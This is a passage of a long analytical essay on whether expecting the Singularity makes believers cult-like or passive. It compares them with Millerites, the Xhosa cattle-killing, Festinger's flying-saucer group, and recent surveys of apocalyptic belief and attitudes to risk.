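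Horgan later asked Yudkowsky, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, why it was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky answered, "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." Whether self-improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion or fizzles out depends on whether each gain is larger than the last, which is a fact about algorithms. Some people would be escapist in either case, so finding escapists among the believers is almost no evidence about which will happen.

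Yudkowsky is right about the forecast, but the cult charge is a claim about people, and it can be tested only by studying them. The same distinction applies to *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), which concluded that believers were relying on faith, with neither argument nor observation to support them. METR's measurements now supply some of the missing observations. But even if the charge of blind faith were still fair, it would not show whether believers hand over their wages or lose their friends when they leave.

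Doctrine is a poor guide to whether a group will become cult-like, because groups with the same doctrine behave so differently. Millions of Americans belong to churches that teach the Rapture, and most of them keep ordinary jobs, see doctors and change churches when they like. If a few of these churches take control of their members' lives, something besides the teaching must explain the difference.

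### Which differences from religion matter

Believers point to several differences between the Singularity and the Rapture, including that the Singularity would have natural causes. But a leader can claim special insight into algorithms as easily as a revelation from God. Natural causes do make the forecast easier for outsiders to check, though this protects a group's members only if they listen to outsiders.

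Some believers also think the Singularity might end badly. Kurzweil and Moravec promised a paradise, but Yudkowsky told Horgan that good outcomes would take hard work, which the people in charge might have little incentive to do. His version is less like the Rapture, but believers might have to give up more for it. A believer can wait for a result that God guarantees, but if everyone may die because a project finished a month late, its leader has a reason to ask people to give up their weekends and savings and to keep quiet. Doubt about whether the Singularity will come at all has the opposite effect, because someone who gives it a one-in-five chance will probably keep her pension and her friends.

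The best of these arguments is that insiders get no special treatment. According to Maisonneuve, Anissimov wrote that superintelligence would affect everyone on Earth. A Singularitarian who quits can therefore expect the same future as her former colleagues, whereas a Christian who thinks that only her church will be saved risks her soul by leaving it. This deprives Singularitarian leaders of a powerful threat, but they can still make a former member feel guilty by telling her that other people may die because she left.

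### How the forecast could change a group

The most obvious way the belief could lead to control is through the size of the stakes. Members of the SL4 mailing list wrote of the "most critical event in human history", and almost any request looks small beside that. Ben Goertzel, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, told Maisonneuve that he would not hesitate to annihilate himself in favour of some "amazing superbeing", though he was not asking anyone else to do so. If high stakes produce high demands, we would expect groups to ask more of their members as their estimates of the danger rise, and leaders to defend particular demands by pointing to what might happen otherwise.

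A group may also believe that it alone can act. Yudkowsky wanted a vanguard to prepare for superintelligence, and Hughes found messianism among Yudkowsky's followers. A member who thinks that only a dozen people understand the problem will find it hard to leave, and her colleagues will find it hard to expel a brilliant man who mistreats her. This belief should matter less as the field grows. In 2003, someone who wanted to work on Friendly AI had hardly anywhere to go except Yudkowsky's institute, but in 2026 she can leave one AI company for another, or for a university or METR. If so, the early institutes were at greater risk than today's companies, although the companies' staff expect the Singularity much sooner.

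Secrecy is a further risk, and believers can have good reasons for it. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world, Yudkowsky imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers could share work on AGI without publishing anything that might hasten disaster. He thought it would never happen. If it did, the researchers could not ask outsiders to check their reasoning, and could not easily complain about how the project treated them. Stigma can also isolate believers, even if nobody intends it. A woman whose family laughs at her forecast will talk about it mostly with people who take it seriously. If secrecy and stigma matter, secretive groups should have more trouble than open groups with the same forecast, and stigma should have become less of a problem as the forecast has become more respectable.

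Another possible cause is deference to a founder. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that several people thought the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, provided the raw material for a cult. But Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. The article puts more weight on his readers, some of whom arrive looking for an authority they can trust. If so, control should develop around anyone willing to act as that authority, even if they aren't the most famous writer. This fits the groups that have attracted the most serious accusations, Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians, which formed around people other than Yudkowsky.

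A group that expects superintelligence in two years may decide that it has no time for a trial period, a second opinion or an appeal. An unknown date could be worse, since the group would never know when it was safe to rest. Yudkowsky said that even on his island he would be working to an "unknown deadline" and would not feel relaxed. Researchers could test whether shorter timelines have this effect by tracking the same groups as their forecasts change. Some prominent forecasters have moved their dates several years closer in 2026. If shorter timelines do have this effect, groups that follow those forecasters should now be deciding faster and consulting less.

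A group can isolate its members from critics without sharing any forecast. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who studied people subjected to Chinese Communist "thought reform", used the term "milieu control" for control over what they could hear and say. He listed it among eight themes of what he called totalism, along with a "sacred science" that nobody may question and "doctrine over person", which teaches people to distrust their own experience when it contradicts the theory. If isolation is the main cause of mistreatment, the time members spend with outsiders should predict it better than their beliefs about AI do.

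These causes could easily reinforce one another. Secrecy keeps critics away, so nobody challenges the founder's estimate of the stakes, and the group then uses that estimate to justify more secrecy. A group could become very cult-like this way without anyone intending it.

### Yudkowsky's account of cultish drift

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards becoming a cult unless its members keep resisting, because people favour their own side, compete for status and admire leaders too much. His example was Wikipedia, whose leading administrators allegedly had a secret mailing list and were obsessed with banning critics. One had supposedly banned an editor as a spy because he was so productive. Yudkowsky thought ordinary human tendencies could explain such behaviour without any hidden flaw in the idea of an encyclopedia.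 He compared resisting them to cooling a house, which warms up again once someone switches off the air conditioning.

On this view, a group can become cultish even if its cause is true or noble and even if it is committed to reason. Yudkowsky's example was the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand, which praised rationality and still became, in his word, "semicultish". He thought people should ask how cultish a group is, and in which areas, instead of whether it is a cult. Scientists, for instance, can check whether journals favour famous authors and how well anonymous review prevents this favouritism.

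One of his readers questioned whether there were more ways for a group to be cultish than sane, as the comparison with heat requires. Another suggested that a group which claims to be rational has at least accepted a standard that critics can hold it to, but a third replied that the group could redefine rationality to exclude the critics' methods. A similar argument took place among effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and overlaps with the rationalist community. A commenter on *EA may look like a cult and it's not just optics* doubted that organisations with a few cultish features are under any pressure to acquire more, and preferred to criticise specific harms.

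Yudkowsky offered examples and an analogy, but no count of how many groups become cultish. Plenty of unusual causes must simply lose members until nobody turns up, instead of becoming cultish. His claim is also compatible with the charge against Singularitarians. Even if every cause tends to become cultish without effort to prevent it, one that combines enormous stakes with a deadline may do so faster.

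### Whether beliefs or methods of control matter more

Sociologists and psychologists have argued for decades about why people commit themselves to controversial religions. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed the theories that followed the deaths at Jonestown in 1978, from brainwashing to the ways wider society pushes or pulls people into joining. If methods of control explain everything, belief in the Singularity is incidental, and a group with the same methods and a different belief would do the same harm.

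Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who defended the idea of brainwashing, had seen many such groups firsthand. In the 1960s he toured America by bus, visiting religious communes, where he washed dishes and prayed with the members (Allen, 1998, *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*).

In *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, Anthony and Robbins (2004) argued against the strong version of brainwashing theory, in which techniques such as hypnosis overpower a passive victim. They pointed out that most of Lifton's Western subjects had only gone along with their captors under threat. The few who changed their convictions, such as a priest he called Father Simon, had been all-or-nothing thinkers long before their arrest. A 1956 review of American prisoners in the Korean War likewise found that those who embraced their captors' ideas had already been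 somewhat sympathetic.

Their evidence on religious movements came partly from Robert Wuthnow's survey of the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s, which asked about interest in Eastern religious groups. Among people who knew about new religions, held liberal social views and had few ties to hold them back, seven in eight felt drawn to these groups and half had taken part in one. Among those who scored very low on his measures, as few as 5 per cent felt any attraction. Stress and a lack of purpose made little difference on their own.

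This is good evidence that recruits choose groups that suit them, but much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, since a person can join freely and still find it very hard to leave. Anthony and Robbins still thought belief mattered, and argued that an extreme ideology, a controlling group and a certain kind of personality work together. If they are right, the same Singularitarian forecast could be harmless in an office full of sceptics and dangerous in a shared house where several people want to be told what to do.

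Scholars still disagree about brainwashing, partly because they use the word to mean different things. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2020) found that some writers use it for a state of mind and others for a social programme of harsh punishment, forced confession, isolation, hard labour and intense study. An observer can record such a programme without deciding whether it destroyed anyone's free will. Kent and Lindquist also describe a field divided between those who fear state interference in religion and those who fear exploitation. Scholars on both sides have testified in court, and some controversial religions have sponsored research.

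*The Brainwashing Myth*, whose author lost two sisters and a nephew at Jonestown, rejects brainwashing as an explanation for what they did, even though it would excuse them. It argues that people apply the term to groups they disapprove of, but do not say that armies brainwash soldiers to kill.

### Separating the belief from ambition

Much of what looks cultish about Singularitarians is common among people attempting something difficult. The Manhattan Project had secrecy, isolation, a deadline and an admired scientific director. Singularity University had a grand mission, a famous founder whose books served as textbooks, and more than 1,200 applicants for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. But the course lasted nine weeks, and Geraci reports that a writer for Popular Science rejected the word "cultish" and called the participants "stunningly sane brainiacs".

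To find out whether the belief itself makes groups more cult-like, researchers would need to compare groups that started in the same years with similar sizes, workloads and ambitions. Some would expect the Singularity, while others might be climate campaigns, cryptocurrency start-ups or meditation centres. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which features make a group high-demand, since, as *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult* notes, there is no established academic checklist. They would also have to include groups where nothing newsworthy happened.

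Suppose researchers found 40 Singularity groups and 40 others. If four Singularity groups and two of the others became high-demand, that would be weak evidence of a difference, because chance alone would put at least four of the six on the Singularity side about a third of the time. A split of eight to two would be stronger evidence, since chance would put at least eight of the ten on that side only about 4 per cent of the time.

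Researchers testing whether expecting the Singularity makes groups cult-like should match the groups on what they were like at the start, before the forecast had time to change them. The expectation may lead some groups to isolate themselves. A comparison of only equally isolated groups would then hide that effect, and researchers might find no difference and conclude that the belief was harmless.

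## What earlier movements did when they expected the world to be transformed

Long before computers, many groups expected the world to change completely within their lifetimes, and a few predicted the exact day. Their members had to decide whether to plant a crop, campaign against slavery or keep seeing friends who thought they were deluded.

### The Millerites and their farms

William Miller, a farmer from upstate New York, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by March 1844. After March passed, his followers eventually settled on 22 October. According to the New England Historical Society's *William Miller Convinced Thousands of Millerites the End Was Near*, they numbered between 50,000 and 100,000 by then, most of them in eastern and central Massachusetts.

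Popular histories describe Millerites who gave up on ordinary life. *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (Harold Larrabee, American Heritage, 1964) reports that many gave away or abandoned their property and that some let their crops go to ruin. *Maybe You Noticed the World Didn't End in 1844* (GBH, 2015) reports that some sold everything they owned. There is no reliable count of abandoned farms, so we don't know how many people did this.

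Many of the stories about the Millerites reached modern readers through Clara Endicott Sears's 1924 book *Days of Delusion*, according to Land (1994) in *The Historians and the Millerites*. Sears used documents from the 1840s, but also collected people's memories of events eighty years earlier, some of them second-hand. She described believers who gave away their property, put on white "ascension robes" and waited in graveyards. Textbooks repeated these stories, and the legend kept growing. A 1994 textbook included the claim that some Millerites bought their robes on credit because they expected Judgment Day to cancel the debt.

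Francis Nichol, who edited the Seventh-day Adventists' church paper, attacked the stories in 1944. He found that the reports of robes and insanity rested on hearsay, though he admitted there had been some fanaticism. Most reviewers found him convincing, and historians began to leave out the robes. But Nichol saw himself as the Millerites' defence lawyer, and the historian David Rowe later concluded that he had sometimes deliberately misinterpreted evidence and that his case was unprovable. The robes are doubtful, but it is quite likely that some Millerites neglected their farms, since people who expected to leave the earth on 22 October had little reason to dig potatoes for the winter.

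Even so, the neglect was probably brief for most people. The October date gained wide support only in August 1844, after farmers had planted that year's crops. According to *Millerites*, most of those who watched the sky on the October date had heard the warning only recently, and their commitment varied.

Observers could easily blame the Millerite forecast for problems it had not caused, such as insanity. *Millerism and Madness* (Numbers and Numbers, 1993) concluded that Millerites were no more prone to mental illness than their neighbours. It quotes the superintendent of the asylum at Worcester, Massachusetts, who attributed nearly 7 per cent of a year's admissions to Millerism. But Worcester was in the middle of Millerite country, so many of his patients would have been Millerites anyway. Doctors of the time also believed that religious excitement drove people mad, and would have looked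 for it in a patient's history.

The most committed Millerites worked very hard. They ran newspapers, raised money and sent out preachers, using methods borrowed from the reform and revival campaigns of the day. The movement diverted some people's energy from other causes. Miller's chief publicist, Joshua Himes, had been an active abolitionist in Boston, and the abolitionist editor William Lloyd Garrison complained in 1843 that Miller's theory had made many people lose interest in reform.

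Millerites at first stayed in their own churches, but in the summer of 1843 the preacher Charles Fitch called on them to leave. Taylor, in *Origins of Millerite Separatism*, attributes the separation to their theology, because those who thought Millerism was the only way to be saved regarded any church that opposed it as sinful. Other historians whom Land reviews put more weight on the churches' hostility, or on the newspapers and fundraising that had already given Millerites an organisation of their own. All three causes were probably at work, so we can't conclude from their history that a deadline for Christ's return would have isolated them by itself.

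### What the Adventists built

After the Great Disappointment, many Millerites left the movement. Others decided that they had misunderstood the prophecy, and one group organised the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863. The church opened a health institute at Battle Creek, Michigan, in 1866 and a college there in 1874, and later founded hospitals and universities around the world.

These Adventists still expected Christ to return soon, but they no longer set a date. This may explain a good deal, because a farmer who expects the world to end "soon" still needs food until then, while one who is certain it will end in October can ignore any work that would only benefit him later.

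Adventists built many hospitals even though they expected the world to end soon and a hospital takes many years to repay its cost. They saw healing and teaching as part of their mission, so the work had value however soon the end came. Someone who expects AGI soon might still train as a nurse for the same reason.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Other believers, like the Millerites, had a reputation for neglecting their crops. The historian Richard Landes, in his preface to Searle and Newport's *Beyond the End* (2012), lists several such reports, from Christians in about the year 200 to the European followers of Shabbatai Zvi, a rabbi who claimed to be the Messiah, in 1666. The worst case on his list is much better documented than the story of the Millerites' robes. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting because a young prophet named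 Nongqawuse had said that the dead would then return with new herds. About 40,000 people starved.

The prophecy was easier to believe because a lung disease was already killing the cattle and the British had taken much of the Xhosa's land.

These Xhosa believed that the new world depended on what they did, and they destroyed their own food supply to bring it about, so it would be wrong to call them passive. Activist believers in the Singularity often say that they differ from people who only wait for it. The Xhosa case shows that believing your actions matter can be much more dangerous than waiting, if the belief is false and the action is hard to reverse.

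### Waiting for the millennium or building it

Nineteenth-century Protestants had an argument much like the one between people who think the Singularity is inevitable and people who think it can be steered. Both sides were sure of a coming millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ described in the Book of Revelation, but they disagreed about whether human effort had any part in it. Premillennialists, including Miller, expected Christ to return first and establish the millennium himself. Postmillennialists expected him to return at the end of it, and thought Christians had to bring it about by converting people and improving society.

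Many historians connect the postmillennial view with reform. The revivalist Charles Finney told audiences in the 1830s that the millennium could come to America within three years if the church did its duty. Some of his converts, such as Theodore Weld, became leading abolitionists, and Timothy Smith argued in *Revivalism and Social Reform* (1957) that revivals like Finney's did much to produce the reform movements of the period. Premillennialists expected Christ to replace the world soon, so they had less reason to reform it. Dwight Moody, the best-known American evangelist of the 1870s, compared the world to a wrecked ship and said God had given him a lifeboat and told him to save all he could.

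This contrast has large exceptions. Lord Shaftesbury, who spent decades campaigning to limit the working hours of children in British factories, was a premillennialist. Joseph Bates was a moral reformer before he became a Millerite. Several historians whom Land discusses think that Millerism attracted reformers because it promised the ultimate reform, all at once. Expecting to help build the millennium also didn't always lead people to support reform. Jack Maddex showed in 1979 that some Presbyterians in the American South had this expectation and also defended slavery, which they thought could be part of the millennium.

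It is also hard to tell whether premillennialism caused people to give up on reform. It spread in America after the Civil War, when hopes of steady moral progress had suffered badly. Some people may have given up on reform first and then adopted a theology that suited their mood. The historian George Marsden attributed conservative evangelicals' retreat from social reform in the early twentieth century mainly to their dislike of the liberal "Social Gospel", which treated reform as the heart of Christianity. By then, premillennialism had been popular among them for decades, and many of its supporters had run missions for the poor.

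The parallel is therefore useful but loose. It suggests that people who think their effort counts are more likely to join campaigns, as Hughes's account of fatalism would lead us to expect. Yudkowsky, though, fits neither group. Like the premillennialists, he expects disaster if things continue as they are, but he agrees with the postmillennialists that people can change the outcome.

### Bellamy's clubs and the Russian rocket pioneers

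Secular forecasts have also moved people to act. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a man from Boston falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that poverty has disappeared. Private monopolies had merged until only one was left, and the nation had taken it over without violence. Bellamy said he meant the book as a serious forecast. His characters describe the change as the inevitable result of industrial evolution.

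Readers of Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* worked to bring about the future it predicted. Within about three years, they had founded well over a hundred "Nationalist" clubs, named after their plan to nationalise industry. Members lectured, petitioned and campaigned for public ownership of gas and electricity works. Many later moved into the new People's Party, and the clubs faded in the mid-1890s. Bellamy had encouraged their efforts, writing that his readers' children would surely see the new age and that the readers would too, "if we deserve it by our faith and by our works."

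People who joined a political club were probably already interested in politics, so the clubs are weak evidence that the forecast made anyone more active. But they do provide good evidence that believing a change is inevitable doesn't always make people passive.

In Russia, a similar hope contributed to rocketry. The librarian Nikolai Fedorov taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to defeat death and bring back everyone who had ever died. The resurrected would need somewhere to live, so people would have to settle other planets. Later writers called this tradition Russian cosmism. In the 1870s Fedorov found books for Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a nearly deaf teenager who was educating himself in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked.

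Tsiolkovsky became a provincial schoolteacher and spent his spare time on the mathematics of spaceflight. In 1903 he published the equation that connects the speed a rocket can gain to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that is fuel:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the exhaust speed, *m*₀ the mass of the rocket with its fuel and *m*₁ its mass once the fuel has gone. To reach three times its exhaust speed, a rocket must start out about twenty times as heavy as it ends up, which is why Tsiolkovsky later proposed rockets that drop their empty stages. Friedrich Tsander, an engineer who had come across this work at school and longed to fly to Mars, helped to found a rocket group in Moscow in 1931. Its members joked that its initials stood for "group of engineers working for nothing". They launched the first Soviet liquid-fuelled rockets in 1933, and one of them, Sergei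 Korolev, later led the team that launched Sputnik.

How much of this came from Fedorov is uncertain. He and Tsiolkovsky may never have discussed space travel, and Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne's novels for his interest in it. Fedorov also gave his followers a task but didn't predict that it would succeed by a certain date, so cosmism is a better guide to the effects of an enormous goal than to those of a forecast. The rocket engineers could also measure their results, because each test showed whether their engine worked.

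### What Festinger's team reported

Some of Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates may pass without a Singularity, so it matters what believers do when a prediction fails. The usual answer comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and aliens in flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

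Festinger's team expected the group to become more fervent when no flood came. They thought people feel discomfort, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, when they have to hold two beliefs that conflict. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by admitting that she was wrong, but that is painful. If she converts other people instead, their agreement makes the belief seem more likely to be true. The team predicted this response under five conditions:

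- the believer is deeply convinced, and the belief affects how she acts;
- she has done something for it that is hard to undo;
- the belief is specific enough for events to refute it;
- events do refute it, and she recognises this;
- other believers support her.

A programmer who had left university and spent her savings because she expected AGI by 2028 could meet all five in 2029, if she lived among people who had done the same.

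According to the book, Martin's group had avoided publicity and made little effort to recruit. When the saucers failed to appear, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned newspapers to report the message. On Christmas Eve they sang carols outside and invited the public to watch. The book concludes that Martin and her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, kept their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

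### What Kelly found in the archive

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had recently become available in Festinger's papers, and with UFO magazines of the time. He argues that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's aliens had told her in April to spread the news, and a UFO magazine published Charles Laughead's letters about the prophecy in September and October, although the book says that nobody printed the first of them. On 18 December, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". The authors also seem to have classified the same behaviour differently depending on when it happened. Early in December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a burial plot, and they treated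 this as part of a period with little recruiting. When she did much the same with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, after the aliens had missed an appointment, they called it an example of the group's new energy.

The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, gave a passionate speech about faith. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message saying that the flood had been called off only after this. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, invented a dream about a flood to gain the Laugheads' trust, and later pretended to write down messages from aliens for another member.

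Afterwards, the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. She later attracted new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Festinger also changed the story. The 1956 book described only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan as heavily committed. A year later, he wrote that Martin's group had 25 to 30 people who "believed completely".

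Kelly's evidence on the recruiting and the interference is very strong, because most of it comes from the people he accuses. The evidence on lasting belief is less clear. Martin and the Laugheads were threatened with arrest or commitment to a mental hospital, which could have broken up the group even if its faith was intact. They also kept believing in messages from aliens. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that their belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed, and that Kelly should have paid this more attention.

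Kelly and Gulyas disagree partly about what counts as keeping a belief. An engineer might expect the Singularity by 2030, see nothing happen and move the date to 2040. She has then abandoned her prophecy by Kelly's standard, but may be as committed as ever by Gulyas's.

### Whether groups survive a failed date

The general theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point to thousands of later experiments. In one from 1975, Christians read an article that denied Jesus was the son of God, and those who accepted the article as true believed more strongly in his divinity afterward. The Harmon-Joneses have built much of their careers on the theory, and they had to defend it against a large replication in 2024. Participants in that study shifted their opinions to match an essay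 they had written, but the theory predicted a larger shift among those who chose to write it, and choice made no difference. An hour-long experiment is also weak evidence of whether a group will hold together for years.

Field studies are more relevant, and they give little support to the claim about recruiting. According to Kelly's review, a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group failed to reproduce the result, and two other studies found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully after their predicted dates passed. A Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm.

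Whether groups usually survive a failed prophecy is more disputed. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed three decades of research and concluded that many do. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study, and that collapse is the most common outcome even in the published cases. Of five groups that an earlier review gave as examples of survival, Kelly reports that two fell apart at once, one lost most of its strength, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

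Kelly also found that groups do better when they base a prophecy on something widely accepted, such as the Bible, than on a leader's private revelations. The Adventists could go back to Daniel and look for Miller's mistake, but Martin's followers had only her revelations to go on. If the same is true of Singularity groups, those that rely on published trends should be able to revise their forecast after a missed date, while those that rely on one person's special insight should be more likely to collapse.

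### The movements that history forgets

Land cites a count of at least fifty writers besides Miller in Britain and America who expected Christ to return between 1843 and 1847, almost all of them now forgotten. If most of their readers went on farming and paying their debts, they left little for journalists or historians to write about, and the Millerites look more typical than they were. Landes thinks that for every violent apocalyptic movement there are dozens of smaller, peaceful ones, whose members often went back to productive work after their disappointment. He bases this on impression rather than a count, but peaceful groups are the ones that would be missing from the record.

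The religious cases also differ from the technological one in what believers can do. Millerites could not hasten or delay Christ's return, but AI engineers can build the machine they expect or refuse to. Competition may tempt them to build it faster because they think others will, which helps make the forecast come true. AI researchers also see new results every month that they can check their expectations against, whereas Miller's followers had no evidence before October 1844 that could have settled the matter.

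## Surveys of belief and behaviour

Historians know most about the believers who attracted attention. Surveys can also reach people who expect the world to end soon but still go to work, so they should give a fairer idea of how common passivity is. But most surveys record beliefs rather than behaviour, usually only once per person.

### Five questions about the end of the world

Until recently, psychologists who studied belief in the apocalypse mostly asked whether people thought it was near. Matthew Billet, then a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, suspected that this left out too much. Petrova explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) that some movements that expected the end started revolutions while others waited passively, so the expected date alone is unlikely to predict what believers will do.

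Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, developed a fuller questionnaire. They tested it in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, including students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. The final version has 25 items and measures five dimensions:

- closeness, or how soon the end will come;
- human causation, or whether people will bring it about;
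- divine causation, or whether God or another supernatural force will;
- personal control, or how much influence the respondent feels she has over it;
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

The main survey, in mid-2025, covered 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. After answering the 25 items, each person read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). The technological risks included unregulated AI. Respondents rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10 per cent of America's GDP,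 imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

Nearly a third of participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. The team recruited people to get a mixture of religions, so this is not a precise national estimate, although StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) cites national polls in which 29 to 39 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. In most of the religious groups, younger people held stronger beliefs about the end than older people did. On the question about lifetimes, this is partly because younger people have longer left to live. If a 25-year-old woman and her grandmother both expect the end in 2060, only the younger woman is likely to say it will come in her lifetime.

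### Who wanted to do something about the danger

People who thought the world would end soon rated the risk they had read about as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against it. People who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risk as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism.

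This is evidence against the simplest form of the passivity charge, that anyone who thinks time is short will give up on the world's problems. It also supports Hughes's view that fatalism causes passivity, since the people least willing to act were those who thought the matter was in God's hands. People who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept drastic measures, though they also tolerated more risk.

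People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they were also more willing to support extreme action to prevent it, which puzzled the researchers. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain this. The survey's choice of actions may be part of the reason. Someone who looks forward to the end of the present order might be happy to overthrow the government, whatever danger this was supposed to avert.

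Together, the beliefs had a moderate effect, accounting for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who knew only two respondents' scores on the five dimensions could correctly guess which of them thinks the risk is more severe about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. StudyFinds also reports that political conservatism explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in beliefs about the end. It sets this figure beside the 15 per cent, but the two are not comparable because the 15 per cent refers to variation in responses to risk. StudyFinds does not report how much of the variation in extreme action, the measure closest to behaviour, the beliefs explained.

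Even asking people whether they support extreme action doesn't directly measure their behaviour. A person can tell a researcher that the government should spend a tenth of GDP on AI safety and then do nothing about it herself. Someone else might work sixty hours a week on the problem and think martial law is a terrible idea.

### What Billet told the press

Billet went further when he spoke to journalists. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, he said that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change and have children, and that beliefs about the Mark of the Beast undermine vaccination against COVID-19. His survey measured neither vaccination nor plans for children, and the remark about motivation fits badly with his finding that people who expected the end soon wanted more done about global risks. His comment to DW was much closer to the data. He said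 that such people fear these risks more than others do and want to take costly action to stop them.

Dread and support for action can go together. A student may want her government to ban coal and still be too miserable to join a campaign. But Billet's survey cannot show whether this happens often, or whether the beliefs cause anything. Anxiety might lead a person both to expect the end of the world and to rate every risk as severe. Controlling for neuroticism helps, but only as far as a short questionnaire can measure that trait.

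The findings about risk also come only from the American sample. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* suggests they may apply in Canada, where people think about the end of the world in similar ways, but acknowledges that the team did not test this directly.

### Where the Singularity would fit

Billet's team did not recruit Singularitarians, so what follows is an inference from what Kurzweil and Yudkowsky have written and said.

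| Dimension | Kurzweil's version | Yudkowsky's version |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | About 2045 | Possibly soon, at an unknown date |
| Human causation | High, through a trend that nobody steers | High, through the decisions of people who build AI |
| Divine causation | None | None |
| Personal control | Low | Some, mainly for people who work on the problem |
| Emotional valence | Good | Bad, unless someone solves the problem first |

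If the American results carry over, people who share Yudkowsky's view should see the risks as severe and support drastic measures against them. The prediction for Kurzweil's followers is less clear, because their optimism should make them more tolerant of risk and more willing to support extreme action, but a low sense of personal control should make them less tolerant and less willing.

People who believe that God will end the world may oppose trying to prevent it for reasons that also apply to people who do not believe in God. If they oppose prevention because they think nobody can stop what God has decided, then someone who thinks nobody can stop the law of accelerating returns should react in the same way. But if they oppose it because they trust God and think it wrong to resist him, there is no reason to expect the same reaction from an atheist whose forecast is based on chip prices.

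The wording is also a problem because it can miss people who expect a Singularity. Hughes notes that Kurzweil expects a posthuman civilisation by 2050 that has solved hunger and climate change. Someone who looks forward to this might well deny that the world is going to end, and would then score low on closeness despite expecting the greatest change in history within 25 years.

### End-times belief and climate policy

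An older study seems to contradict Billet's. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, found that Americans who believed in Christian end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies to curb global warming. They attributed this to believers expecting society to have less time left. A carbon tax costs money now and does most of its good decades later. A voter who expects Christ to return in 2050 has no reason to pay for a cooler climate in 2080, even if she cares about other people.

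The same reasoning would apply to anyone who expects the Singularity in 2040. But Christian end-times theology combines two beliefs that Billet's team measured separately: that the end is near and that God will bring it about. In their survey, people who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme action, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing. The believers Barker and Bearce studied may therefore have opposed climate policy because they thought God was in charge rather than because they thought time was short. If so, Singularitarians should not share their attitude unless, as Becker says of Altman, they expect a superintelligence to take God's role and fix the climate.

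This comparison is weak evidence, because only about a fifth of Billet's respondents, some 280 people, read about environmental risks, and martial law is a very different policy from a carbon tax. Other research on religion and climate has not settled the matter. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on beliefs about the end of the world as mixed, and cites research on mostly evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than destruction.

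### Pinker's survey

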